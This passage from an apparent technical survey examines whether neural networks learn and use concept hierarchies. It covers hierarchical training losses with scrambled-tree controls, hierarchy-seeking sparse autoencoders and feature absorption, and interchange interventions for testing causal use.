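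Later studies of other kinds of explanation found similar risks. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when people's first choice differed from an AI system's suggestion, they switched to the suggestion 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

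*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often answers that people judged correct were wrong. This rate was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. A bare path such as "animal, then mammal, then cat" is closer to a one-sided explanation, because it leaves out the alternatives at each fork.

Showing the probabilities at the forks makes a tree more useful. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for pictures where their tree's probabilities were close to even at one fork but strongly favored one branch at the others. About half of the top results contained two objects that could each have been labeled as the correct answer. Such searches can help people find ambiguous labels in a dataset, whether or not the network computes its answer by following the tree.

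## Training networks on correct and scrambled hierarchies

Wan and colleagues had to train the network to suit their tree before it matched an ordinary classifier on 100 classes. Many other researchers also train networks on a hierarchy, usually to improve accuracy or make mistakes less absurd. Some repeat the training with a scrambled hierarchy. If the scrambled hierarchy works equally well, the concepts in the original can't explain the improvement.

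### Putting a hierarchy into the loss

The usual cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, depends only on *p*, the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose a hierarchy puts cat and dog under "animal" and leaves truck on its own. Given an image of a cat, a network that assigns 60% to cat, 30% to dog and 10% to truck gets the same loss as one that assigns 60% to cat, 10% to dog and 30% to truck, although truck is a worse second guess than dog under the hierarchy.

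Bertinetto and colleagues, in *Making Better Mistakes*, changed the loss in two ways. One uses soft labels, which give part of the label to classes near the correct one. If *C* is the correct class, the share for any class *A* is

label(*A*) = e^(−*β* *d*(*A*, *C*)) / Σ_*B* e^(−*β* *d*(*B*, *C*))

Here *d* is the height at which the tree joins the two classes, divided by the height of the whole tree, and the sum runs over all classes *B*. A larger *β* concentrates the label on the correct class. Our tree is two levels high. Cat and dog join one level up, so *d* is 1/2, while cat and truck join at the root, so *d* is 1. With *β* = 4, the numerator is 1 for cat, 0.135 for dog and 0.018 for truck. Dividing by their sum gives a label of 86.7% cat, 11.7% dog and 1.6% truck. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the three classes, weighted by these shares.

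The other method weights the loss by level. The probability of cat equals the probability of "animal" times the probability of cat given "animal", so −ln *p* is the sum of one penalty for each fork. Bertinetto and colleagues give the finer forks less weight. In the table, the fork between cat and dog counts half as much as the one above it.

| Network's answer for a cat | Ordinary loss | Soft-label loss | Loss weighted by level |
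|---|---|---|---|
| 60% cat, 30% dog, 10% truck | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 60% cat, 10% dog, 30% truck | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Both new losses penalise the second answer more. If we scramble the tree so that cat sits beside truck, the two rows swap their values in the last two columns, and training favours truck as the second guess.

Contrastive losses normally pull a pair of pictures together in the network's representations if they share a class and push them apart if they don't. *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (Shi, 2026) also pulls together pictures of different classes from the same group. *SEAL* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) pushes pictures apart less strongly when they are closely related.

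### Accuracy with a hierarchy

Researchers disagree about whether hierarchical objectives improve accuracy. *Hierarchy in Vision Models*, a 2024 literature review by Stevens, concludes that "hierarchical objectives never outperform regular objectives". "Never" is too strong, since the review lists a contrastive method that reached 79.1% on ImageNet, compared with 77.6% for cross-entropy.

Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) report wider gains in *When Labels Have Structure*. They give the network an output for every node of the tree, add each node's probability to those of its ancestors, and spread the label along the path from the correct class to the root. This method beat cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset.

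Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge*, had mixed results with a loss based on class hierarchies. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 54.2% on ImageNet and from 56.5% to 61.9% on NABirds, a set of North American bird photographs, but fell from 55.4% to 54.6% on CIFAR-100. One of their explanations is that classes with similar meanings don't always look alike. The hierarchy may also have partly made up for a weak baseline. Their ordinary networks used squared error instead of cross-entropy, and the network they used for ImageNet, a ResNet-50, reached 79% in *Hypernym Bias*.

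Changing the labels can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the concepts in the tree, so better accuracy doesn't show that those concepts matter. Label smoothing, for example, gives every class the same small extra share of the label, which makes networks less overconfident without any hierarchy. A scrambled tree keeps the changed labels but removes the sensible groups.

### Mistake severity under a random tree

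Bertinetto and colleagues measure the severity of a mistake by the height at which the tree joins the wrong answer to the right one. In our small tree, calling a cat a dog has severity 1 and calling it a truck has severity 2. They found that ImageNet classifiers made fewer mistakes over the years, but the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on 1,010 species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with a biological taxonomy. The table gives some of the results with the real taxonomy.

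| Training | Wrong answers | Average severity of a mistake | Average severity over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Soft labels, *β* = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels, *β* = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

In the last column, a correct answer counts as 0. Softer labels made the average mistake milder, but with *β* = 10 the network made so many more mistakes that the average over all pictures got worse. A low average severity per mistake can come from adding many minor mistakes, so it means little without the error rate.

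They then randomised the tree and trained again. Mistakes became much more severe, but in several settings the network identified more species correctly than it had with the real tree.

The severity result partly reflects the scoring method. Each network was scored on the tree it was trained on, so a network trained on the random tree did well only if its mistakes stayed within random groups. Networks mostly confuse species that look alike, and a random tree scatters those species. The bad score shows that training could not easily override this tendency, but it doesn't show that people would find the network's mistakes more absurd.

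Bertinetto and colleagues suggest that the real tree may stop a network from exploiting chance correlations that lower its error but generalise badly. A simpler explanation may lie in the labels. With *β* = 4, the label for a cat picture gives cat about 7 times as much weight as dog under the real tree, and about 55 times as much under a scrambled tree that places cat beside truck. The scrambled tree therefore trains the network to separate cat more firmly from dog, the class it is most likely to confuse with cat. If this is the reason, a lower error under a random tree is not evidence that the random tree describes the data better.

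Flores Garcia, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition*, show how much random trees can vary in their effect on performance. They trained networks to recognise instruments from a few recordings of each, using a loss weighted by level and a tree based on how instruments produce sound, and tested them only on new instruments. They also made ten random trees by repeatedly swapping instruments in the real one. The best random tree matched the real tree on F1, a score that balances missed instruments against false identifications, but the network trained with it made more severe mistakes, as measured on that random tree. Training with the worst random tree gave significantly lower F1 than training without a hierarchy.

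The best random tree's score is partly a result of picking the best of ten. Even so, an experiment with only one scrambled tree could have found either no loss of accuracy or a clear loss, depending on the tree.

### Random groups when labels are scarce

He, Liu and Han found a much larger effect in a harder task. Their method sorts unlabelled pictures into classes, half of which have no labelled examples. For the CUB bird dataset, it gets about 1,500 labelled pictures of 100 species and has to sort about 4,500 unlabelled pictures of 200 species. It learns coarse groups, such as bird families, alongside the species. The table shows the share of unlabelled pictures it sorted correctly.

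| Coarse labels | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.2% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| None (the method they built on) | 60.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Half random | 51.2% | 48.5% | 40.7% |
| All random | 30.3% | 29.6% | 33.2% |

On birds, correct groups added 6 percentage points, while random groups subtracted 30. He, Liu and Han conclude that the gains come from the meaning of the hierarchy and not just from having one. The random groups show that not just any hierarchy helps, but they don't show that biological families are better than other groupings, such as birds with similar colours, which might also have helped.

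Even the correct groups did not always improve accuracy. When He, Liu and Han added only the coarse classifiers, accuracy on birds fell from 60.3% to 57.0%. It rose above 60.3% only when they added their contrastive loss, and reached 66.2% when they also trained the coarse and fine predictions to agree.

### Scrambling without changing the tree's shape

In a September 2026 study, Shi scrambled the hierarchy more carefully. The task was retrieval, which means ranking a collection of pictures by their similarity to a query picture. Shi trained a small network on NABirds, using fixed image features from DINOv2 as input. The NABirds hierarchy places each class of bird under a parent group, and each parent under one of 22 larger groups. The shuffled version kept the same classes and group sizes but changed which classes and parents were grouped together.

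Each score below is the average of three training runs. A score of 1 means every matching picture ranks above all the others. The second column leaves out pictures from the query's own class, and the third leaves out pictures from its whole parent group, so that easy matches don't inflate the scores. The test used classes and parent groups that were not in the training data.

| Training | Same class | Same parent, different class | Same larger group, different parent |
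|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 0.672 | 0.190 | 0.423 |
| True hierarchy | 0.546 | 0.241 | 0.539 |
| Shuffled hierarchy | 0.587 | 0.156 | 0.288 |

The true hierarchy gave better results than the shuffled one on both kinds of group in all three runs. The groups are the same sizes in both hierarchies, so the difference must come from which birds are in them. But both hierarchies made the network worse at finding birds of the same class, the true one more so. This resembles the lower error under a random tree on iNaturalist.

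The comparison has two weaknesses, which Shi acknowledges. All three runs used the same shuffle, so they show how much the result varies between runs but not between shuffles. Shi also chose the length of training separately for each version, using other pictures. Training made 119 passes through the data with the true hierarchy and only 2 with the shuffled one, which may be why the shuffled version lost less of its ability to recognise classes.

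### Why the costs of scrambling differ

These experiments measure different things. Bertinetto and colleagues tested whether a network could learn a random tree. Shi trained on a shuffled tree and tested on the true one, so even a network that learned the shuffled tree perfectly would do badly. The score in *SEAL* is the share of images classified correctly, so random groups lower it only by making the classes harder to learn.

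The task and the amount of labelled data also matter. On iNaturalist, every species had labelled pictures, so the network could learn each species directly even if the tree was nonsense. In *SEAL*, half the classes had no labelled pictures, and the known birds had only about 15 per species. The method has to guess the coarse group of an unfamiliar bird from its resemblance to known birds, which is impossible if the groups are random. It then adjusts its species predictions to fit that guess.

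A random hierarchy also lowered performance outside image recognition. *TaxoMFM* (2026) describes a model that predicts health conditions from the bacteria in a person's gut. Its average score for classifying gut health was 0.74 with species alone and 0.67 with a random taxonomy of the same shape as the real one.

Some experiments scramble the order of the names in a hierarchy but leave its groups intact. *AnimalCLAP* (2026) trained a system to recognise animals by sound, using text that lists each animal's class, order, family, genus and species. Putting these names in random order lowered accuracy, and the system's wrong answers were less often in the right genus or family. Each animal's family is still in the shuffled text, so the experiment tests how to present a hierarchy, not whether its groups are right.

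*TaxaAdapter* (2026) tested both kinds of change in a system that generates pictures of species from their taxonomic names. With the correct names, the system scored 73.6% for showing the right species. Replacing the higher ranks with those of another species lowered the score only to 71.1%, while shuffling the order of the ranks lowered it to 43.4%. The test included just one species per family, so the lower ranks were enough to identify each species. False families and orders hardly affected the system, so the larger drop alone is not good evidence that it depends heavily on the hierarchy.

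### Representations designed to be hierarchical

Some researchers choose a kind of representation that should suit any tree, instead of teaching a network a particular one. Hyperbolic representations place pictures in a curved space where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. In Matryoshka representations, named after the nested Russian dolls, the first few numbers are trained to work as a shorter representation by themselves. The short version might then hold broad categories, and the later numbers finer ones.

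Shen, Farhadi and Kusupati (2023), in *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?*, tested both with HierNet, a collection of 12 datasets drawn from ImageNet. Each dataset has 10 or 17 broad classes, each containing two narrower classes, such as brown bear and ice bear under "bear". They clustered each network's representations and measured how well the clusters matched the broad and narrow classes.

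MERU, a hyperbolic version of CLIP, did no better than CLIP. A Matryoshka version of ResNet-50 separated narrow classes better than the standard version once its representations had more than 64 numbers, but on most datasets it was no better at recovering the broad classes. It did better at both levels only on four sets of closely related classes. Shen and colleagues conclude that these designs don't generally capture hierarchy better than standard ones, though they may have other uses, such as faster search.

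Shi also found that geometry mattered less than the training objective. On CUB, switching from ordinary to hyperbolic space raised the average score for finding related birds by 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the loss. Replacing a loss that assigns target distances with the contrastive loss raised it by 0.041 to 0.049. It is therefore premature to call a representation hierarchical because of its geometry before comparing it with one in ordinary space. HierNet's comparison also covers only similarity, not computation.

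### Learning a hierarchy and using it

When a correct hierarchy beats a scrambled one, the classes it groups together evidently share something that a network can learn from the data. If the groups also work for new classes, as in Shi's test, the network hasn't simply memorised them. This is good evidence that a taxonomy suits the data, but more than one taxonomy can suit the same data. He, Liu and Han grouped the same car models once by brand and once by type, such as SUV or van, two groupings that cross each other like the size and colour of the blocks. With DINOv2 features, accuracy was 77.1% with brands and 77.7% with types, compared with 71.5% for the method without a hierarchy.

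Success after training doesn't show that the original network already used the hierarchy, as with Wan and colleagues' trees. In Shi's experiment, the score for larger groups rose from 0.423 to 0.539 when training included the hierarchy. The DINOv2 features stayed fixed, so they must already have contained information about those groups. But this shows only that later layers could have used the information, as Zaeem and Komeili argued about retrained layers.

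A network that has learned a hierarchy perfectly may not use it to compute its answers. For example, a network could have one detector each for cat, dog and truck. When the cat detector is on, it gives cat a score of 4, dog 2 and truck 0. Softmax turns these scores into 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the soft label from the earlier example. If the dog detector does the same with cat and dog swapped, and the truck detector raises only the truck score, the network achieves the lowest possible soft-label loss on every picture. Clustering its weights would pair cat with dog. Yet the network has no detector for "animal" and no step that identifies an animal before identifying a cat.

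Adding an output for "animal" doesn't solve this. The networks that Chan and colleagues trained have such outputs, but the last layer computes them at the same time as the class outputs. Changing only the "animal" score leaves the order of the class scores the same, so it can't change which class the network picks.

He, Liu and Han discard their coarse classifiers after training and keep only the one for the finest classes. The network's features may still separate bird families, and the network may rely on that separation to classify species. Testing this would require intervening on the features that seem to represent a family.

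## Hierarchies among features found by sparse autoencoders

Most of the trees described so far arrange classes or words that people chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of features from a network's activations, and researchers name the features afterwards. A hierarchy among these features could come closer to the classification Platnick wanted, one that doesn't presuppose the theory it is used to test. But a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features at a time, which discourages activating one feature for a general concept and another for a specific one.

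### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Individual units may then respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to untangle them. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature activations *f*, most of which are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

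*f* = max(0, *W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

The matrix *W*dec contains one vector for each feature, and these vectors make up the dictionary. The two *b* terms are constants. To rebuild *x*, the decoder multiplies each active feature's vector by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises every active feature. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest activations. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

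### How a child feature absorbs its parent

Suppose a network represents tennis with the first number in its activations and a tennis racket with the second. A picture of a tennis court gives (1, 0), and a picture of a racket gives (1, 1), because a racket is also a sign of tennis. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both activations perfectly.

| | Separate features | Absorbed parent |
|---|---|---|
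| Vector for "tennis" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector for "tennis racket" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active for the court | tennis | tennis |
| Active for the racket | tennis and tennis racket | tennis racket only |
| Total activation for the court | 1 | 1 |
| Total activation for the racket | 2 | 1 |

In the second dictionary, the racket vector already includes the tennis part, so the "tennis" feature must stay off when a picture shows a racket. The encoder does this by subtracting the second number from the first. If 20% of pictures show tennis without a racket and 5% show a racket, the average total activation is 0.30 with separate features and 0.25 with the absorbed parent. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "tennis" feature is active only for tennis without a racket. Many sparse autoencoders keep every dictionary vector at length 1. The merged feature would then need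 an activation of 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 for separate features.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that, in a setting like this one, the penalty falls steadily as the child takes over more of the parent. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a feature for the word "short" activated instead.

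The penalty can also erase the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider several children of one parent that are active together, such as apple and banana under fruit, with a fixed price *λ* for each active feature. If *k* children are active and each differs from the shared direction by an amount *α*, separate features cost *λk*. A single "fruit" feature costs only *λ* but leaves an error of *α*²*k*. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

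*λ* > *α*²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With *α* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. In all 30 synthetic settings, the switch happened within 15% of the predicted threshold.

A dictionary with too few features causes a different distortion. *Feature Hedging* (2025) gave an autoencoder only one feature to represent both a parent concept and a child concept that was present in a fifth of the parent's cases. The feature became a mixture of the two, and its alignment with the child was about a quarter of its alignment with the parent. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't fix this.

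### Ways of getting a hierarchy

The simplest method is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and look for a hierarchy afterwards. If one feature is nearly always active when another is, the first is treated as the parent of the second. This test misses some true parents because of absorption, and it also finds false ones. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" that was assigned a child feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on political words. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, so it passed the test as a parent of many unrelated features.

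They therefore add a second condition. They train a simple classifier to find the direction that best identifies the child's concept, and require both the parent's vector and the child's to point towards that direction. The political feature fails because the time feature's vector has little similarity to the direction the classifier finds.

Matryoshka training is designed to prevent absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations by itself, then a larger part that includes it, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the smallest part contains only "tennis". If "tennis" is active for the racket, it rebuilds (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the racket feature has absorbed it, the smallest part returns (0, 0) and the error is 2.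 Training penalizes this extra error, so it favors keeping the parent active. However, the smaller dictionaries could still have the mixing described in *Feature Hedging*.

Other designs build parents and children into the autoencoder. H-SAE, introduced in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, gives each top-level feature its own small dictionary of children. In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, a child can be active only if its parent is, and training periodically moves inactive children to new parents. The rules of both autoencoders make parents and children active together, so finding them active together is no evidence about the network.

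### Tests with a planted hierarchy

Nobody knows the true list of features in a language model, so researchers also test these methods on artificial data with a hierarchy they built in. Bussmann and colleagues generated vectors from a small tree in which a child feature could appear only with its parent. The ordinary autoencoder's parent features switched off when their children were active, while the Matryoshka version kept them on and recovered vectors close to the true ones.

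In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) constructed a feature hierarchy with a different geometry. Features on different levels were at right angles, as in Park and colleagues' theory, but features on the same level could be similar to each other. They varied how similar these features were, then compared the similarities among the learned vectors with those among the true features. Existing autoencoders, including Matryoshka autoencoders, distorted the true pattern of similarities.

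Their own method, matching pursuit, preserved it both within and between levels. Matching pursuit picks the feature that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains.

Matching pursuit did worse in a much larger test. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of those features in 128 trees. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features, since real language models probably also have more true features than the dictionaries trained on them. For each learned feature, they found the true feature it most resembled and checked whether the two were active at the same times.

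Matryoshka dictionaries did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, so the information was recoverable. Matching pursuit rebuilt the activations most accurately but found the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstructions improved while its features got worse. They conclude that its reconstructions used accidental overlaps between the features' directions.

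The two tests used artificial hierarchies with different geometries. Costa and colleagues controlled how similar features on the same level were, whereas the larger benchmark gave parents, children and siblings random, nearly perpendicular directions. Which method scores best therefore depends partly on what the researchers assumed a hierarchy looks like. A good score shows that a method can find that kind of hierarchy when it exists, but not that a real network has one.

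### What a good feature hierarchy requires

Until recently, each method had its own test of success. In June 2026, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues set out seven requirements in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and tested six methods against them. The table gives a measure for each requirement. None of these measures needs a correct hierarchy for comparison.

| Requirement | Measure |
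|---|---|
| Each feature has a clear meaning | Average similarity between the pictures that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's pictures are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings have something in common | Similarity between the siblings' average pictures |
| An active child implies an active parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
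| The parent is at least as active as the child | How often this holds when both are active |
| An active parent usually has an active child | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and children grow stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its most active child's |

They tested six methods. Three were an ordinary autoencoder that keeps the 64 largest activations, matching pursuit, and H-SAE. Two were kinds of Matryoshka training: one uses nested dictionaries, like the method of Bussmann and colleagues, and the other rebuilds the activations several times with different numbers of active features. The sixth, EWG-SAE, divides the features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties.

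The activations came from images processed by CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that handles both text and images. For CLIP and DINOv2, Grandien and colleagues used 500,000 images to build each hierarchy and another 500,000 to evaluate it. H-SAE has its own hierarchy. For the other methods, the researchers linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was active, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. They removed very small groups and features with too many children, and allowed a feature to have several parents.

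This procedure guarantees a high score on the fourth requirement, so the other measures are more informative. The table shows the size of the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Each dictionary had about 6,140 features.

| Method | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features on the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (top 64) | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
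| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Except for the Matryoshka version with nested sparsity, the methods produced almost nothing beyond two levels. Even in that version, the clearest step from general to specific was between the first two levels, and deeper features often looked nearly redundant. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy for CLIP, probably because subtracting one feature's contribution makes similar features less likely to be chosen next. When Grandien and colleagues linked the matching pursuit features by another measure, they got a hierarchy of about 500 features, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the links.

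The ordinary autoencoder did surprisingly well on meaning. Its child features were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings had something in common. But active parents often had no active child, and when both were active, their activation strengths matched poorly. Grandien and colleagues call one form of this mismatch soft absorption, where the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Every method had many groups with this pattern, including the Matryoshka dictionaries, which otherwise reduced absorption.

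H-SAE showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its parent and child features were consistently active together, as its design requires, but its score for children being more specific than their parents was close to zero, while random links would score 0.5. One parent feature responded to pictures of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that theme, and the pictures that most activated one child had no evident theme.

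The examples suggest that H-SAE scored near zero because the children were incoherent, not because it had learned a sensible hierarchy upside down. The measure counts a feature as general if its pictures differ a lot, so it can't distinguish a broad concept from a set of unrelated pictures. It works better when every concept is coherent, as in ImageNet's own hierarchy, where Grandien and colleagues found that it put 94% of the links in the right order.

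*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, by contrast, concluded that H-SAE does learn hierarchical meanings. That study used Gemma 2 2B's activations on Wikipedia articles, so differences in data and settings may explain the different results. But the picture experiment shows that building a tree into an autoencoder doesn't guarantee that the tree is meaningful.

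### A hierarchy that no dictionary would contain

Some of the learned groupings make sense only given how the network was trained. In one CLIP hierarchy, a general feature for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Billiard tables don't look like swimming pools, and WordNet gives the two meanings of "pool" separate entries. But because CLIP's training included text, pictures described with the same word can end up with similar representations.

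A test against WordNet would count this group as an error, although it probably reveals something true about CLIP. Because the group didn't come from anyone's taxonomy, it is more convincing evidence about the network than a branch everyone expected. The same hierarchy put angels under birds, perhaps because of their wings. But both examples concern similarity, and Grandien and colleagues didn't test whether CLIP uses a general "pool" state when it matches a picture with a description.

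### Features with several parents

In September 2026, Shen, Cai and colleagues argued in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that a tree is often the wrong structure for relations between features, because a tree allows each feature only one parent and some features are special cases of several broader ones. Their main example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to mentions of the appellant in a lawsuit. One of its three parents responds to expressions about appellate courts, another to words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and the third to the parties to a case.

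Adding more links would also add false ones, so the AG-SAE method evaluates each possible set of parents as a whole. All the parents must usually be active when the child is. Their combined contribution must match the child's better than any smaller or competing set does, and the child must still add something of its own. The resulting graph guides further training of the dictionary, and the process repeats until both are stable.

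The appellant feature clearly passes. It was active in 484 places, and all three of its parents were active in 442 of them. The three parents were active together in only six other places. Together they scored 0.55 for matching its contribution, compared with 0.45 for the best pair and 0.25 for the best single parent.

They also planted a graph of 24 features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. AG-SAE identified the correct parents for all 24 features, while the other methods did so for 8 to 10. The tree methods could have scored at most 16 because they can't give a feature two parents, but they found only two of the eight single parents, which a tree can represent. AG-SAE also rejected all 32 false relations that the researchers had prepared, such as those between features that were merely correlated.

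In Gemma 2 2B, 24% of the features with a parent had more than one. The features depart even further from a single tree in that 65% of them had neither parents nor children, so a drawing of one well-connected branch can easily give the wrong impression of the whole dictionary.

Shen and colleagues compared methods on real activations by checking whether each link held up on new text, whether the child added something beyond its parents, and whether a language model rated the link as sensible without being given the method that produced it. The HSAE in the table, which links dictionaries of different sizes, is a different method from the H-SAE that Grandien and colleagues tested.

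| Method | Absorption score (lower is better) | Links that passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, links added afterwards | 51.4 | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, several parents allowed | 12.7 | 25.4% |
| HSAE | 10.2 | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 18.8% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2 | 69.6% |

Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest reliable links, so reducing absorption isn't enough to get a good hierarchy. Tree SAE also used fewer active features, which improved its absorption score. AG-SAE has an advantage on the first two checks because they resemble the criteria it uses to choose its links. Its lead was smaller on the check of meaning, which is more independent of those criteria. The language model accepted 77% of AG-SAE's single-parent links and 69% of the ordinary autoencoder's. The gap was wider for links with several parents, at 75% and 58%.

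### Describing the dictionary or the network

The two tennis dictionaries show why even a tidy hierarchy may reveal little about the network. Both perfectly reconstruct the same activations from the same network. In the first, "tennis" is active whenever "tennis racket" is, so a test based on co-activation makes "tennis" the parent. In the second, the two are never active together, so the test finds no link.

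The size of the dictionary can have a similar effect. Bussmann and colleagues studied a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words and names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily", which had its own feature. Grandien and colleagues likewise tested six methods on the same CLIP activations and found between 0 and 1,372 parents, depending on the method. The methods' relative performance was similar for all three networks, so Grandien and colleagues attribute most of the difficulties to how people train the autoencoders.

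Repeating the training doesn't settle the question either. The sizes of the hierarchies in that study barely changed between runs, but hierarchies of the same size can contain different features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful features in each run.

These autoencoders also read all their features from a single layer, so a link from parent to child isn't a step in the network's computation, as it would be in a decision path. Tree SAE activates a child feature only if its parent is active, but that rule is part of the autoencoder, not the language model.

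The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can affect the network's output. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma for the first letter of "short" and removed the contribution of the "short" feature. The score for S fell sharply relative to the other letters. When they instead removed only the part of the feature's vector that did not point in the "starts with S" direction, there was no significant effect.

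Gemma was therefore using the general information even though the dictionary's "starts with S" feature did not activate. On this view, a hierarchical dictionary that keeps the parent feature active can correct a distortion caused by the sparsity penalty, and so describe the network better than a flat one.

Shen and colleagues offer further support. For each of the 26 letters, they found the feature that best indicated that a word started with that letter, then added or removed it while Gemma processed new prompts. Removing AG-SAE's features changed the model's scores by an average of 3.91, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary autoencoder's features. Adding them changed the scores by 4.79, compared with 4.22. Random directions and unrelated features had almost no effect.

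These experiments are good evidence that some general features correspond to information the model uses. They are weaker evidence for the links between parent and child features, because they measured how changing one feature at a time affected one answer, not whether changing a parent affected its children as the graph predicts. AG-SAE's advantage per feature shrank from 21% with one feature per letter to 5% with two. For 20 of the 26 letters, the ordinary autoencoder's best two features had more effect than AG-SAE's best one. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining into one feature what the ordinary autoencoder had spread over two.

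## Intervening inside language models to test whether a hierarchy is used

To test whether a network uses a hierarchy, researchers change an internal state that supposedly represents one of the hierarchy's branching points and check whether the network's answers change as the hierarchy predicts. They often do this with interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's internal state while it processes one input into its processing of another.

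### Copying a state between inputs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the state of interest, then runs it on the base and overwrites the same state with the recorded values. The later layers then run as usual on the altered state.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the procedure with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two inner units:

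*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. That happens only when both inputs are 1, so the output is always correct.

Suppose a researcher thinks *h*₁ stores the first input and *h*₂ the second. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the hypothesis is right, copying *h*₁ from the source should make the network compute its answer as if both inputs were true. But *h*₁ is 0.60 for the source and *h*₂ is 0.94 for the base, so the sum is only 1.54 and the answer stays "false".

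Each unit holds a mixture of the two inputs, because the weights rotate the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees. Rotating the state back separates the inputs. The researcher can then copy the first value from the source, rotate the state forward and let the network finish. The sum is now 1.88 and the answer changes to "true".

This test is based on causal abstraction, which links each variable in a simple algorithm to a part of the network's state. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if altering the network's state always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of base and source combinations for which the network, after copying, gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

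A high accuracy can be misleading. The "and" network has 16 combinations of base and source, and copying the unrotated *h*₁ fails only on the one described above, so the wrong state scores 94%, compared with 100% for the right one. Even a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts "true" for only four combinations.

### Searching for the right state

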